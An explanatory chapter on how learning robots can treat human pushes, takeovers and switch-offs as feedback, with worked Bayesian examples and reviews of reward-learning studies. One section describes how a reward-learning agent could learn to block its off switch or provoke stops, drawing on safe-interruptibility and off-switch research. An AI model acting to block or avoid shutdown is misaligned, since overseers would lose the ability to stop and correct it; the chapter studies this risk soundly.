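# Physical Correction and Shutdown as Feedback to a Learning Agent

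## Three ways a person can intervene on a learning agent

A learning agent is a machine or computer program that acts, receives information about the results, and changes how it acts later. People near such an agent need a way to correct or stop it while it runs. Roboticists study this mainly so that the machine does its job the way the person beside it prefers, while AI safety researchers worry more that a capable agent could learn to keep people from stopping it. Both groups start from the idea of an intervention, which is any act by which a person changes or ends what the agent is currently doing.

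A robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table. It holds the cup so high that the cup would break if it slipped, and its route passes over someone's laptop. This example is based on one in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), which *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) also uses as its running example.

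A person sitting next to this arm can do three things. They can push it while it keeps working, pressing the cup down toward the table or sideways away from the laptop. They can take over, replacing the arm's actions with their own by hand or by remote control, and then give control back. Or they can switch it off, after which it does nothing further. A push and a takeover by hand may look alike, but during a push the motors keep moving the cup and the person's force adds to theirs, while during a takeover the person alone decides where the cup goes.

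The three acts carry different amounts of information. A push has a direction, a strength and a place on the route. A takeover contains a series of actions, one for each position the cup passes through. A switch-off shows little more than when the person pressed the switch, but it needs no skill and almost no time. Someone who sees that the coffee is about to spill on the keyboard can therefore use it even if they could not steer the arm themselves.

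### What the arm runs on

The arm's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in any situation, including situations it may never meet. For example, given the positions of the cup and the table, the policy determines how far to turn each joint. The policy can be a neural network, or a planned path with a controller that follows it. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of positions on one trip from the cabinet to the table, either planned or carried out. A push changes the trajectory immediately, and the designer decides whether it also changes the policy.

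A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt, the length of the route or the time spent over the laptop. The person's *objective* is how they would score trajectories, with a weight on each feature. Someone worried about the laptop puts a heavy weight on staying clear of it, while someone in a hurry cares more about the length of the route. The usual symbol for these weights is θ.

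Only the person has the true weights, and the arm works from an estimate. The estimate in this example is bad because the arm's software scores only the length of the route, so its highest-scoring trajectory is a straight line, high in the air and over the laptop. Losey and colleagues assume that a designer or user has already supplied the right list of features, which leaves only the weights to find. This is a considerable assumption, because if nobody thought to list the laptop, no adjustment of the other weights can represent the person's wish to avoid it.

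The objective is also called the *reward function*, and the score it gives is the *reward*. Learning from reward, or reinforcement learning, proceeds by trial and error. The arm tries a movement, sometimes a random one, and receives a number. Its software raises its estimates for the actions that came before high numbers and lowers them for the rest, and the policy shifts accordingly. The estimates include later reward, so lifting the cup out of the cabinet can earn credit for a delivery ten seconds later. In practice a designer writes the reward, and it may differ from what the person wants. An arm that gets one point for each cup on the table, and no penalty for crossing a laptop, will learn to cross the laptop.

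Acting and learning are separate processes. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a new observation can change a robot's next action without changing its model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. Training changes those numbers. So a robot arm can yield when a person pushes it without learning from the push.

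### Four ways to treat an intervention

Every intervention has an immediate physical effect. The designer has four main options for what the software does with the intervention afterwards. Suppose the person brings the cup down halfway through the trip and then lets go.

| How the designer treats the act | Rest of this trip | Next trip |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | The cup rises to its old height and crosses the laptop | Same as before |
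| Evidence about the objective | The arm replans and keeps the cup low | Low from the start, if the software keeps its new estimate |
| Label for the right action | Usually the old policy resumes | After retraining, the arm imitates the person in similar positions |
| Event outside the task | The arm resumes the policy it was learning | As if nobody had stepped in |

The first treatment, traditional in robot control, is to count a push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, that the robot must respond to safely. The robot can hold its planned path regardless, which is dangerous when a person is in the way, or it can go limp and let the person move the arm freely. Impedance control, which the engineer Neville Hogan proposed in 1985, combines the two. The controller pulls the arm toward its planned position like a spring and damps its motion like a shock absorber. The further the person pushes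 the cup from the path, the harder the arm pulls back, and the designer chooses how stiff the spring is. Losey and colleagues describe this as the most popular controller for physical contact between people and robots. It is still used for jobs such as passing objects to people, as in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025).

Under impedance control, a robot arm acts like a spring and returns to its desired path when the person lets go. Someone who wants the coffee low has to keep pressing until the cup reaches the table. In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) explain that the push changes the arm's actual path but not its desired one. Their method bends the next stretch of the desired path in the direction of the push, after which the arm rejoins its original route. This saves the person some effort but does not change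 the robot's objective, so a second laptop further along would require a second push.

This is the right treatment for some pushes. If a passer-by accidentally elbows the robot's arm, the robot should yield, return to its path and learn nothing from the push.

The second treatment takes the push as evidence about the objective. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. Since the robot's path was the best one according to its own objective, the need to intervene implies that the objective was not quite right. The software should therefore look for weights under which the pushed-down path scores better than the planned one, move its estimate toward them, and replan the rest of the trip. "Learning the objective from a push while the robot works" explains how it can do this in the second or so available. Unlike bending the path,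 this method teaches the robot about a feature, so the correction carries over to places the person never touched. In an example from Losey and colleagues, an arm that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second.

The same reasoning applies to the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat switching a robot off as a choice between turning it off and leaving it alone. Switching an arm off ends its current trip, so the feedback can only improve its behavior after someone turns it on again. The weakness of the whole approach is its assumption that the person acted for a reason related to the task. An arm that treats a bump from the passer-by's elbow as a correction will needlessly carry coffee low.

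Takeovers suit the third treatment, in which the person's actions become labels, the correct answers attached to training examples. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed such a scheme in *HG-DAgger* and tried it on self-driving cars. The policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. The system records what the person did in each situation during the takeover, adds these records to its training data and later trains a new policy on all of it.

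When the person releases the arm, its policy has not yet changed. If they hand back control just short of the laptop, the arm may well carry the cup over it. The delay before the policy updates varies between systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a group of methods that leave the original policy fixed and learn a correction to add to it. Those methods update between deployments, after a round of takeovers, whereas the paper's own method updates after each takeover, while the operator is still working.

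A label gives the right action in a particular situation but not the reason for it. The arm may learn to swing left at a certain point on the route. If someone then moves the laptop to the left, the arm can choose its action only by how closely the new situation resembles old ones. But with labels, the designer doesn't have to list features or have a theory of what the person wants. Some systems combine labels with other ways of using interventions. Sirius, a robot-learning system that *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes, uses takeovers both as labels and as evidence of how much people trust the robot.

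The fourth treatment, from AI safety, aims to keep the intervention out of what the agent learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function and ask how to stop human interventions from biasing the agent during learning. Suppose the person halts the coffee arm whenever a child runs through the kitchen. The halts have nothing to do with how the arm should carry coffee, but an arm that counts them as part of the task may find that trips through the kitchen bring little reward and start taking a longer route. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Researchers in this line of work call such an agent safely interruptible ("Keeping interruptions from distorting what is learned" gives the exact condition), and they use *interruption* to mean an imposed stop or forced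 safe action considered for its effect on learning.

After the person lets go, this arm behaves much like the one on a spring. Unlike that arm, it keeps learning from its experience, but it has to leave out one part of that experience. This is difficult to do well. Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply removing the interrupted episodes from the record is likely to introduce its own bias.

The second treatment takes a stop as evidence, which assumes that the arm's objective may be wrong, while the fourth takes it as an outside event, which assumes that the objective is right. Pressing the switch looks the same in both cases. A builder could fit one switch for "you are doing this badly" and another for "there is a child in the way", but a person in a hurry will probably press the closer one.

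### Two questions for the builder

What the agent can infer from an intervention depends on more than where the cup ended up. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, separate the decision to intervene from the change to the robot's motion, and observe that most earlier methods used only the change. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also consider what the robot did before the intervention, including the behaviour the person allowed. If the arm lifts the cup high and the person intervenes only when it nears the laptop, they may have accepted the height but objected to moving the cup near the laptop, or they may have looked up late. Wang and Fitzgerald also note that the decision to intervene does not always reflect whether the robot was failing.

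The second question is whether learning from interventions changes how the agent behaves toward being interrupted. It might, because an agent that earns its reward by finishing can lose reward when someone stops it. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe how this could begin. A robot learns by trial and error, and an operator occasionally presses a button to halt it. On one trial, a random movement happens to block access to the button, so the trial runs longer and the robot collects more reward. The robot may then favour movements that block the button.

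The same could happen with the coffee arm. It gets its point when the cup reaches the table, and a trip that ends above the laptop earns nothing. If its elbow happens to swing between the person and the switch on one trip, that trip ends with a delivery, and the learning rule credits the swing. The arm doesn't need any representation of a switch or a person. Blocking the way only has to be followed by reward more often than leaving it clear. An agent that can plan ahead might arrive at the same behaviour without the accident, by predicting that it can't finish once someone has turned it off. "Giving the agent a reason to leave its off switch working" covers that case.

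The opposite distortion is also possible. If the designer deducts a little reward for every second the cup is in the air, and the deductions end when the arm stops, the arm may learn to provoke a stop to avoid further deductions.

The risk that an arm learns to avoid being stopped depends on how the system uses the intervention. An arm under plain impedance control learns nothing, so it cannot learn to avoid a stop. An arm that only imitates labels has no cumulative reward that a stop could reduce. The risk arises when the arm learns from reward. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that some current systems use takeovers in reinforcement learning, so takeovers can carry this risk too.

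The two questions are easy to confuse because good and bad learning can produce the same record of interventions. Suppose the person stopped the arm five times last week and not at all this week. The arm may have learned to keep clear of the laptop, or to block the switch with its elbow.

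## What a switch-off tells the agent

Jeon and colleagues call a switch-off "a very sparse signal" because it carries so little information, and they note that earlier work had not explained how to learn an objective from one. Their method treats the switch-off as a choice. If someone switches off the arm carrying coffee just before it reaches the laptop, the true objective is probably one under which stopping was better than carrying on.

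### Turning a stop into a comparison

The designer starts by listing the options the person had. With a switch, the person can either turn the arm off or do nothing. The person never sees this list, so the designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the objective.

An objective scores trajectories, and pressing a switch is not one, so the designer needs a *grounding*, a rule that turns each option into a trajectory. "Do nothing" becomes the arm's full planned path to the table. "Off" becomes the path so far, after which the arm holds the cup still in the air until the time for the trip runs out.

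Next comes an assumption about the person. They usually pick the option with the higher score, and they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × its score), so for a switch:

P(stop) = exp(β × score of stopping) / [exp(β × score of stopping) + exp(β × score of continuing)]

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If a designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, this is the rule that adds no further assumptions about that person.

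The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The software keeps a probability for each candidate objective, defined by a set of weights θ. It multiplies each probability by how likely the person's act was under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With many features, the exact calculation is often too slow, so practical systems approximate it.

The two trajectories are identical up to the stop. If the objective sums scores along the trajectory, this shared part cancels out of the formula, so under this grounding a stop is evidence only about what the arm was about to do.

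### One stop in numbers

Suppose the software has only two hypotheses about the rest of the trip. Under A, the path is harmful because the person does not want coffee above the laptop, and continuing scores −4. Under B, the path is harmless and continuing scores +2. Stopping scores 0 either way, β is 1, and the software starts with a probability of 0.1 for A.

The formula puts the probability of a stop at 0.982 if the path is harmful (A) and 0.119 if it is harmless (B). Over 1,000 such trips, the path would be harmful on 100, and the person would stop about 98 of them. The person would also mistakenly stop about 107 of the 900 harmless trips. About 98 of the 205 stops would therefore be on harmful paths, so a stop raises the probability of A from 0.1 to about 0.48.

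On the remaining 795 trips nobody presses the switch, and only about two of those are harmful. If the person lets the arm continue, the probability of A therefore falls to about 0.002. In this example, letting the arm continue is much stronger evidence than stopping it, because under the formula a person facing a harmful path would almost certainly press the switch. A stop multiplies the odds of harm by about eight, while letting the arm continue divides them by nearly fifty.

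The result also depends heavily on β, which the designer has to choose:

| β | Chance of a stop if harmful | Chance of a stop if harmless | Probability of A after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 2 | over 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the designer gets β wrong. They simulated people of varying reliability who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or made emergency stops. Some learners used a default β of 1. Others used a β fitted to how well the person chose when given a known objective. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β led to much better estimates of the objective than the default did.

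Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. If the person never makes mistakes, the true objective remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. But if they do, the probability of the mistake under the true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the coffee example, software that assumes β = 3 assigns a 98% probability to a harmless path being harmful after one slip of the person's hand. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when in doubt. Their study of seven people covered only demonstrations and comparisons, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how reliably people use an off switch.

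### Stops with other causes

Some stops have nothing to do with the path, such as those made because a child runs through the kitchen. Suppose any trip has a 20% chance of such a stop, whether or not the path is harmful. The total chance of a stop is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.982 = 0.986 under A and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.295 under B. Over 1,000 trips, about 99 stops occur on harmful paths and 266 on harmless ones, so one stop now raises the probability of A only to about 0.27.

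Changing β can't replace a term for unrelated stops. The mistakes that β describes become rarer as the stakes rise, but children run into kitchens at the same rate however good the path is. Even a person who never made a mistake would stop 100 harmful trips and 180 harmless ones, so a single stop could not raise the probability of A above 0.36. Software that omits the term will be far too confident.

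More stops provide more evidence if their causes are independent. A second stop at the same point brings the probability to about 0.55, and a third brings it to about 0.8. But if the same child plays in the kitchen every afternoon, three stops may share a cause and should then count for little more than one stop.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction between a person's decision to stop the robot, which depends on what the robot's action is worth to them, and a random failure such as a lightning strike. Only the person's decision is evidence about the objective. A builder could estimate how often people stop the robot for unrelated reasons by sometimes asking them afterwards why they pressed the switch.

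### When nobody presses the switch

The probability of A should fall to 0.002 after a silent trip only if the person was watching, understood where the cup was going and could reach the switch. If they were out of the room, it should stay at 0.1. If there is a 50% chance that they were watching, it should fall only to about 0.06. Even a 90% chance should bring it down only to 0.014, about six times the value when they were certainly watching.

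Even a person who is watching may do nothing without approving of the robot's path. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervene only if the difference is worth the effort. So someone may leave the coffee arm alone because they expect it to turn before it reaches the laptop, or because the switch is on the other side of the kitchen.

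*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns one objective from several kinds of feedback, treats the absence of a stop more cautiously. It models when a person stops the robot. At each step, the chance of a stop grows with the robot's accumulated mistakes, and recent mistakes count for more. A recording that ends without a stop is evidence only that the person had not stopped the robot yet. Statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial the same way.

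This model still depends on an assumption about how readily the person stops the robot. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong by simulating people who were one-twentieth as quick to stop the robot as the software assumed. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to the best possible, policies learned from stops alone fell from 84 to 29 on one task and from 90 to 20 on another, probably because the software treated these people's patience as approval. When the software also had demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, it kept at least 90% of its performance.

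Some systems also use each moment without an intervention as a training label. "Learning from a person who takes over control" discusses this approach.

### What the person objected to

A stop shows that the person preferred the robot standing still to the rest of its planned path, but not what was wrong with that path. If the robot was carrying a cup, the cup may have been too high, too close to a laptop, moving too fast or headed for the wrong table. Every set of weights that scores standing still above the rest of the path becomes more probable, and these sets can differ in nearly every other way.

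The time of the stop can narrow this down. In the two-option version, the software uses only whether the person stopped the arm. Ghosal and colleagues instead treat an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have ended the trip. Suppose that lifting the cup scores +1, crossing the laptop −4 and setting the cup down +2. With β = 1, the chance that the person stops the arm right after the lift is about 66%. If crossing the laptop scored 0, it would be about 10%. A stop at that moment therefore suggests that the lift was fine but crossing the laptop was not. However, their version assumes that the person can see the whole planned trajectory in advance, and someone sitting next to a robot arm usually can't.

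Researchers also disagree about whether a person stops a robot because of what it was about to do or what it had already done. The grounding of Jeon and colleagues uses the first explanation, and the stop-time model of Baur and colleagues uses the second. Wang and Fitzgerald also focus on earlier behaviour. They test two hypotheses: that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until they step in, or that they see it improve to a peak and then decline. If someone stops an arm just short of the laptop, an explanation based on upcoming motion is that they objected to the crossing, while one based on past motion might be that they objected to the high lift or a slow approach.

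*Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it was learning. They tended to step in when its progress had stalled, which gives the backward-looking view a little support. But they were taking over to help the robot finish. Someone who reaches for an off switch because coffee is about to spill is more likely to be reacting to what comes next. A designer could reasonably model takeovers and shutdowns differently, although neither study tested this.

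### Why the person didn't push instead

A switch-off carries extra information if the person could also have pushed the arm. Suppose the software assigns 50% probability to each of two reasons the planned path is bad: the cup is too high, or the person wants no coffee near the laptop. In both cases, continuing scores −4 and stopping scores 0. If height is the problem, pressing the cup down fixes it and scores +2. If the laptop is the problem, pressing the cup down only brings the coffee closer to the keyboard and scores −4.

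If the person could only switch the arm off, they would do so 98% of the time whether the problem was height or the laptop, so a stop leaves the two explanations equally likely. If they could also push the arm, they would switch it off only 12% of the time if the problem was height, but 96% of the time if it was the laptop. A stop would then make the laptop explanation 89% likely.

Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a *meta-choice*. They model it in two stages, where the person first picks a kind of feedback and then an option within it. Each stage has its own rationality coefficient, because someone may correctly decide to push a heavy arm and then push it clumsily.

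An experiment tested the idea in a simulated grid where a robot travels to a goal and some squares contain lava. The objective has one weight for the goal and one for the lava. A simulated person can either switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, switching off is the best choice because every available correction leads through lava, while in another, a correction is best. The experiment compared a robot that used only the content of the feedback with one that also used the person's choice between switching it off and correcting it.

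The robot that used the person's choice between correction and switch-off learned more in both layouts. When the person switched it off, it became more certain that lava was bad, since otherwise they could have corrected it. When the person corrected it, it learned more about how important the goal was, because they could have ended the trip but kept it going. This robot also did better on new layouts, and its advantage grew as the person chose more carefully between the two kinds of feedback. When the person chose at random, and the robot's software accounted for this, both robots did equally well.

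In practice, the software has no direct information about how carefully a person makes this choice, so Jeon and colleagues also tested robots that assumed the wrong level of care. They averaged the results over 50 randomly drawn objectives. If the simulated person took at least moderate care, a wrong assumption hardly changed what the robot inferred. But if the person chose at random and the robot assumed they had a reason, its estimate of the objective was far off and it performed worse. The researchers suggest not making the inference when people don't choose carefully.

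The coffee arm could go wrong in the same way. If the person hit the switch because it was closer, and never thought of pushing, the two explanations should have stayed equally likely. The software would instead assign an 89% probability to the laptop being the problem. In an emergency, people probably think least about which kind of feedback to use, so a builder should be especially wary of this inference when a stop looks like panic.

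### Systems that learn from stops

The best real-world demonstration, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), leaves out the objective. A wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, the person turned off its autonomy, put it back on the sidewalk and let it continue. The researchers collected 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 of these disengagements. They then trained a neural network to predict disengagements from the camera image and the planned steering, and the robot steered to avoid them.

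On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy that imitated the driving in the same data, excluding the stretches just before disengagements, averaged 13.4 metres. A person had to watch the robot constantly, which Kahn and colleagues call tedious and costly.

This robot learned to predict stops, which is different from learning what the person wants. Predicting stops was enough because avoiding them was almost the whole task. The network chose only the robot's heading, so the robot couldn't avoid stops by staying still. A coffee-making arm could avoid them by leaving the cup in the cabinet.

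*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses a simulated moon lander to show the problem with learning only to avoid stops. A simulated supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with an existing method that learns only to avoid stops, the lander was never stopped, but it also never landed because it stayed away from the ground.

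Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy that already performs the task moderately well, and penalises the agent both for being stopped and for departing from that policy. The lander trained this way learned to land, because the stops ruled out dangerous descents and the earlier policy provided the information that it was supposed to reach the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues also made the stops less reliable. With prompt and accurate stops, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time and the older method 62%. When each stop came 32 time steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and the older method fell to 1%, presumably because it attributed the stop to whatever the lander was doing when the stop arrived. RIFT also did well when the supervisor missed most of the moments that called for a stop. Unwarranted stops did more harm, because each one ends the trip and the agent never sees what would have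 come next. RIFT's success rate was 92% when 80% of trips were liable to an unwarranted stop, and 61% when 99% were. All of these supervisors were programs, and like the sidewalk robot, the lander learned a policy, not an objective. Penalising an agent for being stopped also raises the question of whether it should learn from stops at all, which "Keeping interruptions from distorting what is learned" discusses.

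Few researchers have tried to recover an objective from stops. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists emergency stops as a supplement that cannot teach an objective on its own. Results from Baur and colleagues suggest that the number of stops matters. They gave their software only stop observations on three small grid tasks. The resulting policies scored 84, 90 and 46 out of 100 with 256 observations, but 17, 15 and 42 with 64. They found that stops clearly marked the bad regions of a grid but gave little guidance about where to go. Adding stops to a single demonstration raised the score on one grid from 80 to 99.

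These scores are probably optimistic because the simulated people stopped the robot according to the same formula the software used to interpret their stops. Real people don't follow such a formula, and Baur and colleagues leave testing with them to future work.

Other recent work adds little on this point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes emergency stops among the kinds of feedback in the choice model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, but not stops. *TakeAD* (2025) uses disengagements of automated cars, but it trains the driving policy on what an expert did after taking over and does not infer an objective. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also trains a driving model on takeover data.

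The evidence that a robot can learn an objective from people's stops is therefore weak. The choice model gives a clear way to calculate the objective, but none of these studies has compared an objective inferred from real people's stops with what those people wanted.

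## Learning the objective from a push while the robot works

Unlike a switch-off, a push leaves the arm still carrying the coffee, with perhaps ten seconds left, and the person wants the arm to do better in that time. Pressing the cup toward the table shows which way the path should change, but not how far or why.

Bajcsy and colleagues introduced the method for learning an objective from such pushes in 2017, and Losey and colleagues gave the full account in 2021. The software uses the force of the push to estimate the path the person wanted, then compares that path with the one it had planned. It shifts its weights toward the features that the person's path has more of and plans again, while the person's hand may still be on the arm.

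### The problem behind the method

In this method, the objective combines a weighted sum of features, θ · Φ(ξ), with a penalty on the person's effort. Here ξ is a path, and Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along it. The penalty grows with the square of the force the person applies. Because of this penalty, the best outcome is for the arm to do the task the way the person wants without anyone touching it.

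Since only the person knows θ, Bajcsy and colleagues treat it as a hidden part of the situation, alongside the parts the arm can measure, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. The person's force both moves the cup and serves as an observation about θ.

To interpret that observation, the software needs a model of how people push. Bajcsy and colleagues use the choice model from "What a switch-off tells the agent", in which people favour forces that lead to a higher score under their own objective. Treating a push as a disturbance means assuming that people push at random. Any given force would then be equally likely whatever the value of θ, so the arm could learn nothing about θ from it.

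This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and in principle it has a best solution. An arm following that solution would keep a probability for every possible θ and use all of these probabilities to plan. It might lower the cup slightly to find out whether the person pushes it back up.

Nobody can compute that solution fast enough. The arm needs an answer within a few milliseconds to a second, while the person is still pushing. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds to track, plus a weight for each feature. Losey and colleagues point out that the solvers of the time could not exactly solve even a toy problem with four numbers in its state within a second.

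### What the arm gives up for speed

The software plans as if it will learn the true θ at the next time step. This splits one very hard problem into two manageable ones, estimating θ and planning for the current estimate. Under this assumption there is no reason to act to discover θ, so the arm never tries something out to test the person's preferences. The software also plans as if there will be no more pushes. Losey and colleagues want this, because an arm that planned for pushes might leave some of the work to the person.

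The software also keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for each possible value. This is faster because the software updates only a few numbers, whereas the number of possible combinations of weights grows rapidly with the number of features. However, the software keeps no record of how uncertain the estimate is. If a push is equally likely to be about the cup's height or about the laptop, the software computes some mixture of the two, and the result looks the same as an estimate based on good evidence for that mixture.

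Finally, the software works with whole paths instead of single actions. To score a single force exactly, it would have to solve a separate planning problem for every candidate θ to find how well the arm could do from then on. Instead, it plans one path under the current estimate and treats the push as a request for a different path, which is much faster. An arm that plans this way has no prepared response for positions off its path, so a spring-like controller pulls it back. It also can't learn preferences about timing. If someone holds the arm back because it is moving too fast, the method can't learn to slow down, because it bends the path without changing how long the trip takes.

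### From a force to an intended path

The person applies a force at one moment and one place. The software needs a whole path to compare with its plan, and it gets one from the path-bending step that Losey and O'Malley had developed:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path and ξ_h is the path the person presumably intended. U_h has one entry for each point on the path, equal to the person's force at the current moment and zero at all others. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend.

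Suppose the planned path has five points between the cabinet and the table, and the person pushes down at the third. If A treated the points as unconnected, only the third would move, say by 6 cm, leaving a spike in the intended path. Losey and colleagues use a matrix that links each point to its neighbours. With a simple matrix of this type, the five points move down by 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 cm, and both ends of the path stay in place. The 2017 version used a matrix based on acceleration, which gives a more rounded bend.

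Here the bent path is only for comparison, and the arm never has to follow it, unlike in Losey and O'Malley's original method. The path is still a guess, because the person pushed at one place and the software filled in the rest.

### From an intended path to new weights

The software adds up the features along each path and changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

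The weight on a feature goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less. The learning rate α sets the size of the change.

Take two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The planned path scores (0.2, 0.9), so the cup is high in the air and nearly upright. The person presses it down and tips it a little in the process, and the intended path scores (0.6, 0.8). With starting weights of (0, 0) and α = 0.5, the update is:

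- closeness: 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2
- uprightness: 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.05

Before the push, these two features gave both paths a score of 0. Under the new weights of (0.2, −0.05), the intended path scores 0.08 and the planned path −0.005. The negative weight makes the arm slightly favour a tilted cup, which is almost certainly not what the person wanted. "Separating what the person meant from what they moved" addresses that problem.

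The arm then plans a new path. It still has a fixed weight on the length of the route, so it trades closeness to the table against a longer trip. Suppose it can choose among three paths on which the cup is equally upright:

| Path | Closeness | Cost of extra length | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Lower | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
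| Lowest | 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.34 |

After one push, the weight on closeness is 0.2 and the arm switches from the straight path to the lower one. If the person is happy with the lower path, they let go. Without a force to bend the planned path, the intended path is identical to it, so the weights stop changing. If the person wants the lowest path, they have to keep pushing until the weight passes 0.5.

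The method therefore finds weights that are good enough for the person to stop pushing, but they may be far from the true weights. A weight of 0.2 might satisfy someone on this trip but be too small on another, where keeping the cup low takes a longer detour.

### Where the rule comes from

The update looks like a rule of thumb, but Losey and colleagues derive it from the choice model. They assume that people are more likely to intend a path if it scores well and stays near the planned one, since large corrections take effort:

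P(ξ_h) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

Turning this into a probability requires a sum over every path the person could have wanted. There are infinitely many, so Losey and colleagues approximate the sum from the paths close to the planned one. They also assume that the true weights probably lie near the starting weights, with a bell curve of variance α around them. The best estimate is then the θ that maximises

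Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ_start‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update rule. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on θ.

α sets how fast the robot learns, but it also represents how wrong the designer thinks the starting weights could be. A designer who trusts the original programming should therefore choose a small value.

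The derivation also shows a weakness. Each push moves the centre of the bell curve but leaves its width unchanged, whereas in most Bayesian learning an estimate becomes harder to move as evidence builds up. A clumsy push near the end of a trip therefore moves the weights as far as a careful correction at the start, if both change the features by the same amount.

Similar rules already existed for learning between attempts from corrected paths, but Bajcsy and colleagues derived one for physical contact and applied it during the task.

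### Replanning with a hand on the arm

The arm follows the new path under impedance control. The cycle repeats at every time step, so a one-second push produces a series of updates.

The software replans the entire path from the cabinet, including the part that the cup has already covered. Planning only from the current position would be quicker, but the plan would then always start where the person was holding the arm, so the spring would not pull the arm and the person would feel no resistance. Losey and colleagues want the resistance because it lets the person feel where the plan is and judge whether to push again.

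The two simpler treatments from the first section are special cases of this loop. If the software changes neither its weights nor its plan, the arm is under plain impedance control. If it adopts the bent path as its plan but leaves the weights unchanged, the result is path bending.

### Why weights carry over and a bent path does not

When a robot responds to a push by changing a feature's weight, the new weight applies wherever the planner can compute that feature, whereas bending the path changes it only around the place where the person pushed. With the new weight, an arm that someone has pushed closer to one table also moves closer to a second.

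Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating a robot carrying coffee and a person who wanted it to avoid a laptop. Both versions computed the bend the same way. The version that learned weights kept clear of the laptop on its own after four corrections. With path bending, each correction changed only part of the path, and the simulated person needed more corrections and more effort to get the route they wanted.

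Carrying the learned weights forward is a disadvantage when the reason for the push is local. If someone presses the cup down to get it under an open cupboard door, the learned weight will keep it low for the rest of the trip. If the push had only bent the path, the cup would have returned to its old height after the door, as the person wanted. So learning weights is better than bending the path if the reason for the push is on the list of features and applies further along the route. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when an arm should carry its weights over to a new task.

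### Tests in simulation and with people

To find out how much the shortcuts hurt their method's performance, Losey and colleagues compared it with a fuller solution on a problem small enough for both. A point-like robot moved across a plane, and the simulated person wanted it to carry a cup near the table. The fuller solution kept a probability for each of two possible weights, 0 and 1, and started with a probability of 0.1 for the correct one.

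Losey and colleagues measured regret, the score lost compared with the best possible path. When the simulated person pushed as the choice model predicts, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the fuller solution. They call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and plain impedance control. They got similar results when the simulated person did not follow the model but guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far.

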